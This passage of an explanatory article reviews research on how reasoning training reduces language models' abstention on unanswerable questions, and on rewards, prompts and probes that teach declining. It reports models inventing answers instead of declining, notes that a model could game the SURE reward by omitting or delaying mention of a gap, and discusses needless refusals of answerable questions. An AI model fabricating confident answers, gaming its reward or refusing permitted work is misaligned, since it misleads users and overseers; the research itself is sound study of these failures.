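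The argument is sound within its limits, but the paired comparison above is poor evidence for it. Both of its reasoning models learned by imitating written-out reasoning. DeepSeek R1 Distill, for example, learned from the output of the full DeepSeek-R1. Neither model was directly rewarded for right answers, yet they show the largest falls in abstention in Kirichenko and colleagues' study. They may have learned to answer rather than abstain by imitating their training examples, if nearly all of those ended in a definite answer.

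### What happens at the reinforcement learning stage

Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3.1, gives a more direct view, because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies. In the second, direct preference optimization, it learns from pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. The last is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on maths and on instructions that a program can check. Kirichenko and colleagues tested every stage at two sizes:

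| Stage | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference optimization | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Recall fell at the reinforcement learning stage, as predicted, but only by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger. Differences this small are barely detectable with a single run of sampled replies and a judge that errs on 12% of cases. They are also about a tenth as large as the falls in the two models that learned by imitation.

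The sharpest loss came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, in which the 8B model only imitated examples. Its recall dropped steeply on questions with missing context, like the one about the ladder. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included few such questions. On some other kinds of question, recall in the early stages may have been raised by the choice of data rather than the training method, since Tülu's training data included part of CoCoNot, a dataset that also supplies some of the test questions.

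### The hallucination tax experiment

Much stronger evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, who trained four small open models themselves and varied only the problems. Their starting point was a collection of about 40,000 competition maths problems. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to make unanswerable versions in one of five ways:

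- deleting a key piece of information
- making a key piece of information vague
- adding a condition that can't hold
- asking about an object that the problem never mentions
- deleting the question itself

In one problem, o3-mini replaced the set of whole numbers from 1 to 2,015 with "some positive integers". It could choose whichever method suited the problem, or leave the problem alone if every change would look silly. Shi and colleagues call the result Synthetic Unanswerable Math, or SUM.

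Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 and found that about 87% of o3-mini's versions were correct, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. Deciding whether an olympiad problem still has an answer is hard even for people who know the field, and the two reviewers' initial agreement was only moderate. The researchers used 246 human-verified problems for the test set but left the errors in the training set, so perhaps one in eight of its "unanswerable" problems was solvable or otherwise faulty.

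Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to a solvable problem or for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else. Standard training used only solvable problems, so "I don't know" always received 0.

After the standard training, all four models declined to answer less often on all three test sets: UMWP, the SUM test problems and SelfAware, a set of factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of UMWP's unanswerable problems before training and 8% after. Shi and colleagues report that the largest relative falls were more than 80%, but the models' average refusal rates were already low before training, at most about 20%.

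They then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones. The table gives refusal rates after the standard training and after the mixed training.

| Model | UMWP | SUM test problems | SelfAware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
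| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

In one example problem, some consecutive whole numbers are on a blackboard, someone erases one, and the rest average 35 and 7/17. The original version said that the numbers started at 1, but o3-mini had removed this condition. After standard training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. After the mixed training, the same model wrote that the first number and the count were both unknown, and it declined to answer.

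Because the algorithm and the amount of training were the same in both versions, this experiment isolates the cause far better than a comparison between finished models. Reinforcement learning reduced abstention when abstention was never rewarded and increased it when abstention was sometimes rewarded. The mixed training also raised abstention well above its original level, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct going from 30% on UMWP before any of this training to 85% after it.

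A 10% share barely affected the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on the maths sets, but at 30% its average refusal rate reached about 90%. A 1% share made little difference to any of the models.

The mixed training lowered accuracy somewhat. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the four models lost between 0 and 5 points. On problems from a 2023 American competition they lost between 3 and 10, although that set has only 40 problems. Accuracy fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 45% on solvable problems when half the training problems were unanswerable, compared with 55% when none were.

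For the solvable problems, Shi and colleagues report only accuracy, so it is unclear how much of this loss came from needless refusals. A fall from 90% to 85% could mean more wrong answers or more refusals. The same gap weakens their claim that the lesson carries over from maths to factual questions. They tested this only on unanswerable questions from SelfAware, with no answerable factual questions for comparison. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything except a maths problem would also score 99%.

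Their measure of refusal is also narrow. It counts only the exact words "I don't know" given as the final answer, so a model that explained what was missing and asked for it would not be counted as refusing. This makes the refusal rates before training hard to interpret, since an untrained model may decline in its own words. AbstentionBench's broader definition avoids this problem, but applying it requires a judge that can make mistakes.

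### A cause that fits all three results

The right-or-wrong reward explains the result of the experiment by Shi and colleagues, but not why models that learned by imitation also abstain less. Training only on answerable questions would explain both, because a model that sees thousands of problems with definite answers can learn that every question has one, whether it learns from examples or from rewards. Such training would also explain Tülu's early drop in abstention on questions with missing context, if Kirichenko and colleagues are right about the examples.

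This is still a hypothesis. A direct test would train one copy of a model on reasoning traces for solvable problems only, and another on a set that includes some traces ending in a justified refusal. If the second copy still abstained, imitating reasoning traces would not be harmful in itself. Developers can act before anyone runs that test, because checking a training set for unanswerable questions takes little work and the remedy is similar either way.

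### Current frontier models

The models in these experiments are now old, and most are small or open. For the leading models of 2026, the best public figures come from a factual test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models. Jackson and colleagues at the company built the test from 6,000 short questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

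The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining counts as 0. This corresponds to an answering threshold of 50%. The test also has a "hallucination rate", which is often misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. A model that gets 90 questions right, gets 8 wrong and declines 2 has a rate of 80%, even though it got only 8% of the questions wrong.

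In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above 0, so a model that declined every question, which would score 0, would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered more questions correctly.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised version from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Most models score lower on this version than on the original, so comparing scores across the two versions, if anything, understates the gain since 2025.

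A model can score higher by knowing more or by declining to answer more often, and we can tell roughly which from the published figures. The first three rows use the original questions, and the last two use the revised ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
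| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 because it knew more; it was no more likely to decline when it didn't know. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* likewise attributes Gemini 3 Pro's lead at the time mainly to its accuracy. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the current version of the benchmark, but it gives wrong answers to about two-thirds of the questions it doesn't get right, instead of declining. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right but leads overall because it declines so many of the rest.

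Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower rate of wrong answers among its misses, at 4%. However, it isn't among the top three by overall score, which implies that it gets no more than about half of the questions right. A low rate alone is easy to achieve. *AA-Omniscience*, Artificial Analysis' page for the original version, at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

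The spread among the leading models shows that training for reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model guess. An earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis results had a version of Grok 4.20 with reasoning at 17%, alongside GPT-5.5. Developers can evidently build capable reasoning models that often decline to answer, and some have either chosen to do so or succeeded at it more than others.

These figures don't show whether training for reasoning still reduces abstention. They don't compare any reasoning model with its version from before that training, so a model at 69% might have been at 90% or at 40% without it. The questions also all have answers, so they test whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge, while most of the evidence from 2025 concerns questions that nobody could answer. A model could be good at recognizing what it doesn't know but bad at recognizing that a question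 has no answer. Peng and colleagues found that Gemini 3 missed most of the contradictions in altered AIME problems, which suggests that the weakness on unanswerable maths had not disappeared by late 2025, but that result also lacks a comparison with the model before reasoning training.

Lowering the reasoning setting of a finished model can't replace a comparison from before and after the reasoning training, because the training has already changed the model's weights. Jackson and colleagues place GPT-5 at its minimal setting among the models that know a lot but guess too much, alongside models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. To measure the effect of the training, a developer would have to run the version from just before it on the same questions. Companies seldom release that version of their leading models, so for now only they can run this test.

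## Choosing how long a model should reason before it declines

Extended reasoning seems to help a model detect that a question has no answer, and in the broadest comparison so far it made stated confidence more accurate. It does much less to make the model abstain. For example, a dog's owner might ask for a drug dose without giving the dog's weight. The model has detected the problem if its chain of thought mentions the missing weight anywhere. It is well calibrated if it answers 100 mg but attaches a suitably low probability. It has acted on the problem only if its reply asks for the weight instead of giving a dose. A model can do any one of these without the others, so the right length of reasoning depends on which one is failing.

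### How early models notice a gap

Tsvilodub and colleagues studied where in its reasoning a model notices that information is missing. They split complete reasoning chains into sentences and had a second language model mark every sentence that mentioned missing information. The questions came from AbstentionBench and from a set of school maths problems with one quantity removed. They estimated that models notice about a quarter of the way through the chain, based on the position of the first marked sentence on the unanswerable questions.

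That figure is rough. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 87% on more than 700 sentences that a researcher had labelled by hand, which is the average of its accuracy on sentences that mention a gap and on sentences that don't. A judge that wrongly marked just 5% of the sentences that don't mention a gap would still mark at least one of the first 20 in about 64% of chains, so some of the early detections may be false alarms. The judge also counted any remark that a value was unknown, even one that led straight to a workaround.

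In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell from a model's internal activations whether the model was working on an answerable or an unanswerable problem. They used 2,000 pairs of problems from SUM, the set of altered competition problems from the hallucination tax experiment. The probe's accuracy rose steadily as the reasoning went on and passed 80% for most of the five models by the end. Part of the rise may come from the method, since the probe averages its predictions over all the text so far and a longer average is less noisy. Still, the result suggests that some of the later reasoning is useful. A model may mention a gap in the problem early and need more text to work out whether the gap matters.

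Liu and colleagues also interrupted reasoning chains that had failed to end in an abstention and made the model answer immediately. Of the chains that had run out of tokens, more than half gave "I don't know" at one or more interruptions. When the researchers asked why the question was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason, but that prompt tells the model the question is unanswerable, so the result is weaker evidence that the models had already noticed.

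### Noticing without stopping

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, by Gu, Li and colleagues, measures how often models notice that a question lacks necessary information and how often they abstain. On such questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking noticed the problem in 53% of cases and abstained in 21%, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B noticed it in 45% and abstained in 19%. More reasoning might help the Qwen3 model with the 47% of questions where it missed the problem, but for the 32% where it noticed the problem and answered anyway, it needs something that makes it stop.

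A model may run out of tokens more often than it invents an answer. Liu and colleagues allowed 10,000 tokens per response on SUM's unanswerable problems. The small model R1-Distill-Llama-8B ran out in 55% of cases, invented an answer in 28%, and abstained in 17%. Qwen3-14B abstained in 54% of cases but still ran out of tokens in 28%. Liu and colleagues call this "cognitive fixation": the model keeps restating the problem or retrying dead ends, sometimes after recognizing that the problem has no answer.

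*Missing Premise Exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025), as cited by Gu and colleagues, found that reasoning models overthink unsolvable problems instead of checking whether the premises suffice. The amount of extra reasoning varies a lot by model and dataset. In tests by Liu and colleagues, R1-Distill-Llama-8B used about 5,100 tokens on SUM's unanswerable problems and 3,400 on the answerable ones, while Qwen3-14B used about 3,700 on both. The token limit probably hides some of the difference. On the easier word problems of UMWP, both models used more tokens when the question had no answer. R1-Distill-Llama-8B used 1,829 tokens on unanswerable problems and 613 on answerable ones, and Qwen3-14B used 1,279 and 877.

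Tsvilodub and colleagues asked whether training for reasoning was responsible. They compared reasoning models from six families with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers train to follow instructions without the long chain of thought. The instruction-tuned models did better at abstaining than at answering. This result came from four of the six pairs. The reasoning models did better at answering. The length of the instruction-tuned models' replies also didn't depend detectably on whether the question had an answer.

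The researchers conclude that the reasoning training caused the gap. But their main statistic is the difference between answering and abstaining, which would widen even if the training improved answers and left abstention unchanged. At least some of the pairs are also sister models, rather than one model before and after a single stage of training. The result agrees with the drops in recall that Kirichenko and colleagues measured, but the test is no cleaner than theirs.

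The study also tested people on the questions, recruiting 126 participants online and analysing responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw six of 24 questions, chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", and then typed either the answer or what was missing. Participants recognized the unanswerable questions well above chance, though they were better at recognizing the answerable ones. Every reasoning model abstained less reliably than the participants did.

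People took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones. However, the uncertainty in that result allows a difference of around 15%, and the four models that the researchers later fine-tuned wrote chains only about 20% longer on unanswerable questions, so people and models differed much less in effort than in accuracy. The participants also had an advantage, because they had seen examples of both kinds of question and were asked first whether each question had an answer. The models were warned that information might be missing and told to stop if it was, but they did not have to give a verdict before they started calculating.

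### Whether longer reasoning improves stated confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for long reasoning in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They tested six reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on questions from six datasets. Each model answered and then rated its confidence on a ten-band scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons.

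The main measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A model that states 90% confidence on 100 questions and gets 70 right has an error of 20 points. On a set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had an error of 12.9 points, and more than 80% of its answers had a stated confidence in the 85% or 95% band. A reasoning model from the same family was better calibrated, with an error of 4.2 points, although the two models' accuracy was almost the same at 72% and 73%.

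Yoon and colleagues then cut the chains off at successive points. Calibration improved gradually as the reasoning models wrote more, and worsened when the researchers removed the passages in which a model explores alternatives or backtracks. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when prompted with examples of this kind of reasoning. The published figures for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to three decimal places across the main tables. One set is probably a copying error, which slightly weakens the headline count.

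*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the confidence labels experts had given scientific statements. On statements from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, its predictions were 6% too confident with no reasoning and 21.3% too confident with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second set, from the cancer research agency IARC, overconfidence rose from 15.6% with no reasoning to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

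The two results mostly concern different abilities. Yoon and colleagues compared a model's confidence with whether its own answer was right, while the Gemini test compared a model's estimate of scientific certainty with the experts' estimate. A model could overestimate how sure climate scientists are about a statement and still identify which trivia questions it is likely to get wrong. I doubt this difference fully explains why the two studies found opposite trends, since cutting a chain short is close to lowering a budget. Finding out would require applying both measures to the same model.

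A more recent paper adds little to the case against long reasoning. In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue that past some point, reasoning makes a model stick to its first idea and inflates its confidence. They tested several reasoning budgets on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 47 trick questions. Its calibration error fell from 10.4 points with light reasoning to 5.0 with medium and 1.5 with heavy, the opposite of the predicted drift. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 25 points at every budget. By their own definitions, the calibration error can't be smaller than that excess, so at least one set of numbers is wrong.

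None of these studies covers questions without an answer, and good calibration on ordinary questions may not carry over to them. Once a model has assumed that the dog weighs 20 kg, it can justifiably be confident in 100 mg. Gu and colleagues saw something similar in a geometry problem that didn't specify how to choose the points. The original model assumed the usual textbook setup, and its word-by-word probabilities showed little uncertainty as it calculated. Rules based only on the model's confidence in its answer can therefore stop the reasoning at the wrong moment. Liu and colleagues tried a rule that ends the chain once the model is at least 95% confident in its current answer. It reduced runaway chains but tended to increase invented answers.

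### Penalizing reasoning after the gap appears

If a model notices the gap in the first quarter of its chain, the obvious remedy is to train it to stop there. Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward for this and called it SURE. For a chain of $n$ sentences in which sentence $k$ is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \text{acc} - 0.5 \cdot \frac{n-k}{n}$$

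where acc is 1 for a correct answer or a justified abstention and 0 otherwise. If the chain never mentions missing information, the last term is 0. Suppose a model notes the gap in sentence 10. If it stops at sentence 12 and abstains, it earns about 0.92. If it abstains only after 40 sentences, it earns 0.625, and if it ends those 40 sentences with an invented answer, it earns 0.125.

The formula gives an invented answer 0.5 if the chain never mentions the gap, so a model that is going to guess scores higher by leaving the gap out. It could also delay mentioning the gap. The researchers checked for such delays and found that the first mention stayed in about the same place in the three smaller models and moved earlier in the largest, but their check doesn't cover chains that never mention the gap.

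The fine-tuning experiments used three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. The average gain in abstention performance is given as 14.7% in the paper's abstract but 17.5 points in its results section. Reasoning chains became 44% shorter on average, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points.

The penalty on length probably contributed little to the gain in abstention, because two simpler rewards did as well or better. One rewarded only a correct answer or abstention, and the other added a simple penalty for each token beyond a minimum. The token counts in the table are averages across all four models. The other columns cover the 4-billion-parameter models on AbstentionBench, excluding its subjective and false-premise questions.

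| Training | Tokens on unanswerable questions | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,261 | 69% | 72% |
| SURE | 591 | 77% | 72% |
| Accuracy and length charge | 243 | 84% | 64% |
| Accuracy only | 1,170 | 85% | 69% |

The accuracy-only models abstained the most, but their chains were nearly as long as before, so learning to decline evidently doesn't by itself make a model's reasoning shorter. SURE produced much shorter chains than accuracy-only training and did less damage to ordinary answers than the plain length penalty, but its training took more computing than either. Its models also kept more of their ability to reason at length on request. When a prompt stressed the importance of the task, they added an average of 354 tokens on unanswerable questions, compared with 103 for the models trained with the plain length penalty.

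Stopping this training early may also be best. On school maths problems, Qwen3-4B abstained on 77% of the unanswerable questions and got 95% of the answerable ones right after one tenth of its SURE training. By the end of training, those figures had fallen to 73% and 76%.

### Judging answerability first

Gu and colleagues' method, Judge-Then-Solve, moves the decision to the start. The model must first list what the question provides, check whether anything is missing, and write ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE. If it writes UNANSWERABLE, it must stop reasoning and decline. In one example, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices herself, and the question asks how many slices remain. The model notes that the question doesn't give the pizza's total number of slices, so the fractions can't be converted to slices, and it stops.

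The model is first trained to imitate 1,091 examples in this format. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for following the format, giving a final reply that matches the verdict, and being correct. A small extra reward term favours shorter reasoning when the model has wrongly answered an unanswerable question, and longer reasoning when it has failed on an answerable one.

The researchers also tried a prompt, without any training, that told the model to verify first that it had all the necessary information. These are the results on unanswerable and sound questions:

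| Model and method | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Answered sound questions | Correct on sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B, original | 45% | 19% | 100% | 92% |
| DeepSeek 14B, prompt | 57% | 53% | 99.6% | 89% |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 89% | 89% | 92% | 87% |
| Qwen3 30B, original | 53% | 21% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3 30B, prompt | 73% | 66% | 99% | 94% |
| Qwen3 30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 73% | 72% | 95% | 93% |

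After the training, both models abstained in over 99% of the cases in which they had detected a gap, and their replies to unanswerable questions averaged about 350 tokens, down from more than 2,600. With Qwen3, however, a prompt alone produced most of the improvement, and the training didn't make the model detect any more gaps than the prompt did. The main remaining problem is the 27% of questions on which Qwen3 still detected no gap, which a rule about when to stop can't fix.

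A verdict at the start suits problems whose flaw is visible on a careful reading. Most of the training problems are like this because they were made by deleting a premise. In other problems, a contradiction may appear only during the working. Nobody can tell that four given numbers won't make 24 without trying the combinations, so an early verdict on such a puzzle would be a guess. A model that has first judged a problem ANSWERABLE should be able to change that verdict, but the consistency reward favours giving a final answer after it, even a wrong one. Gu and colleagues trained each version only once, which is another reason to treat small differences between methods with caution.

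### Interrupting the chain with a probe

With a probe, software can let the model start reasoning and intervene only if the question seems unanswerable. After each stretch of reasoning, the method of Liu and colleagues estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable. If this exceeds 50% or 60%, depending on the dataset, the software inserts a note into the chain of thought that information may be missing, with instructions to assume nothing the question doesn't state and to answer "I don't know" if the reasoning depends on such an assumption. The software also makes the model finish early.

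On SUM, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 61% of the unanswerable problems, up from 17%, and gave a correct reason on 53%. Qwen3-14B rose from 54% to 78%. None of the five models lost more than about 2.5 points of accuracy on the answerable problems. The probe also worked on UMWP, although all its training problems came from SUM.

Liu and colleagues then removed one part of the intervention at a time. For Qwen3-8B on SUM, the inserted instruction alone raised abstention from 47% to 74%, close to the full method's 75%. Wrapping up early without the instruction raised it to 59%, but invented answers also rose, from 17% to 30%. The same happened with the other models. Chains that would have run to the limit now ended before it, many with an invented answer.

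An independent test was less favourable. Tsvilodub and colleagues built the same kind of probe for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, whose prompt already told it to stop as soon as it saw that information was missing. Abstention accuracy was 79% with or without the probe, and the model with the probe declined a third of the answerable questions. Their SURE-trained model reached 83% and declined 18% of them. Tsvilodub and colleagues designed this competing method and tested it on questions similar to its training questions, but the comparison suggests that a probe adds little once the prompt is good.

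### Which method to use

For most people, the prompt is the place to start, because it requires no access to the model's weights. Changing the prompt more than tripled abstention on Qwen3-30B. The prompt should tell the model to check the given information before solving the problem, and what to do if something is missing. A prompt can't guarantee that the model will abstain, and the DeepSeek model still answered nearly half the unanswerable questions. The prompt also needs testing on answerable questions, where both models lost 3 or 4 points of accuracy.

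Whether to train a model to judge first, rather than only prompting it to, depends heavily on how many questions are unanswerable. If 50 questions in 1,000 were unanswerable, then at Qwen3-30B's rates the trained model would correctly decline about 3 more of them than the prompted one, and needlessly decline about 39 more of the other 950. If half were unanswerable, it would correctly decline 33 more and needlessly decline about 20 more. A medical intake form with many blanks might be like the second case, but a maths tutor probably isn't. The training is easier to justify for the DeepSeek model, which gained far more from it.

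A probe makes sense for someone who runs an open model and can't retrain it, particularly if the flaws tend to surface partway through the work. Users of a closed model can't install one. A probe needs labelled examples for each model and a threshold for each kind of question, and a threshold set too low will cause many needless refusals.

A shorter token budget is the crudest choice. It saves money and ends runaway chains of reasoning, but it cuts off hard but answerable problems along with unanswerable ones. The model may also invent an answer if the software demands a result when the tokens run out. It would be safer to ask the model at that point whether the question contains enough information to answer it, and to accept "no" or "not finished" as a reply. "Not finished" should be allowed because the problem may only be hard.

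## Training a reasoning model to decline what it cannot answer

A developer who wants to train a model to decline must choose a reward, find examples of declining for the model to learn from, and check that the model doesn't decline too often. Tasks beyond the model's ability are harder to identify because they differ from model to model and change as a model improves, so the training has to identify them from the model's own attempts.

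### A reward with three values

The simplest change to outcome-based reinforcement learning is to reward a right answer with +1, a decline with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and one ends in "I don't know". The table shows the advantage that GRPO assigns to each kind of attempt under this reward and the usual reward of 1 or 0.

| Eight attempts | Reward | Right | Declined | Wrong |
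|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 right, 1 declined, 5 wrong | +1, 0, −1 | +1.60 | +0.44 | −0.73 |
| 2 right, 1 declined, 5 wrong | 1 or 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 6 right, 1 declined, 1 wrong | +1, 0, −1 | +0.54 | −0.90 | −2.33 |
| 6 right, 1 declined, 1 wrong | 1 or 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

On the harder problem, the three-valued rewards add up to −3, so their mean is −0.375, and their standard deviation is about 0.86. Declining earned 0, which is 0.375 above the mean, or about 0.44 standard deviations. On the easier problem, the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.70, so declining is about 0.90 standard deviations below the mean. Training therefore makes the model more likely to decline the first problem and less likely to decline the second, even though neither was labelled hard or easy. Declining scores above the mean exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which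 corresponds to an answering threshold of 50%.

A weakness of the method is that it relies on the model sometimes declining on its own. If all eight attempts are wrong, the model still learns nothing. A model that declines once in 1,000 attempts will produce a decline in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. When one does appear among seven errors, it provides a strong signal, with an advantage of +2.65.

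### How much declining should be worth

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fixed the reward at +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for declining. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct, on medical exam questions with four options plus "I don't know". If declining earns a reward of $a$, answering has the higher expected reward only when the probability of being right is above $(1+a)/2$. The last two columns give the percentages of questions answered right, answered wrong and declined after training.

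| Reward for declining | Answering threshold | Granite | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The thresholds explain much of this pattern. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so declining is never better than guessing when it earns −0.5. Before training, Granite answered 47% of the questions correctly. Its chance of answering a typical question correctly was therefore below the threshold when declining earned 0, and at 0.3 it stopped answering entirely. Qwen started at 67.5%, just above the highest threshold. Jha and colleagues attribute Qwen's steadier behaviour to its size, but its higher accuracy may be enough to explain it. Because a reward that suits one model can make another stop answering, developers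 should measure a model's accuracy before choosing the reward. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) instead left the reward for declining at 0 and varied the penalty for errors, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. In their first experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver must work out who lies. Without a penalty, the model got about 84% of the puzzles right and nearly all the rest wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got 77.5% right, declined 19.5% and got about 3% wrong. The models trained with penalties of 1 to 5 declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

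With a penalty of 20, the model declined everything. That penalty puts the threshold at about 95%, and few models are that accurate early in training, so this one probably learned to decline before it had learned to solve the puzzles. Once every attempt in a group is a decline, all the advantages are 0, so training no longer pushes the model to answer. The model with a penalty of 10 almost got stuck too, declining 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%. Starting with a small penalty and raising it later might avoid the problem.

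The second experiment used Qwen3.5-4B and the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while right answers fell only from 88.6% to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but right answers fell to about 63%. Going from a penalty of 1 to 10 gave up about seven right answers for each extra error avoided, which makes sense only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. These figures may slightly overstate the models' performance, because Mohamadi and colleagues chose the best version of each model using the same problems they reported results on.

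The researchers also tested whether a prompt could replace the training. They told 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". No model declined any of the medical questions. GPT-4o declined 21% of the graduate-level science questions, up from 5%. All 11 models are now old, so these results may not hold for current ones.

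A single model that adjusts to a penalty stated in its prompt would be more convenient than a separate model for each penalty. When Mohamadi et al. trained a single model this way on MATH, its rate of declining varied by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for the separate models. He et al. got a range of about 30 points by writing a confidence threshold into the prompt, so the approach can work, but it isn't yet reliable.

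### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and say how confident it is. The software around it can then withhold any answer below a chosen threshold, and the developer can change that threshold without retraining. For this, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If the model gives an answer with confidence $q$, its reward is

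$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 70%, it earns 0.91 when right and −0.49 when wrong, an average of 0.49. If it claims 100%, it earns 1 or −1, an average of 0.40. Honest confidence always earns the most.

The first term of the formula is needed because a reward for calibration alone would give a perfect score to a model that deliberately answered wrong with 0% confidence. Under RLCR, that answer scores 0, whereas an honest attempt with a chance $p$ of being right scores $p^2$ on average.

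Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. Accuracy was similar with RLCR (62.1%) and the usual reward (63.0%), but the calibration error was 3 points with RLCR and 37 with the usual reward. Training on maths also gave almost equal accuracy, with calibration errors of 10 points for RLCR and 26 for the usual reward. On unfamiliar kinds of question, RLCR's calibration error was 21 to 25 points. Its models tended to be overconfident there, so a 90% confidence threshold could let through answers that are right only about 70% of the time.

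Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can decline the right questions. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Separating them depends on how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where chance is 50%. On this measure, RLCR scored 69% on the paragraph questions, and the model trained with the usual reward scored 50%. But the usual model scored 72%, without special training, when its confidence was measured by the average probability it gave to the words of its answer. RLCR did better on unfamiliar questions, at 68% against 60%.

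Mohamadi and colleagues used MATH to compare their method, Reinforced Hesitation, with RLCR plus a threshold. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, and Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when errors were penalized. However, Reinforced Hesitation needs a new model for each penalty.

### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewarded the model for naming what is missing. One problem is to find *x*² + *y* given that cos(arctan *x*) = *x*, but *y* is never defined. The model receives a reward of 0.3 for declining this problem, and another 0.7 if a second language model judges that its explanation matches a reference, which here would be that *y* is undefined.

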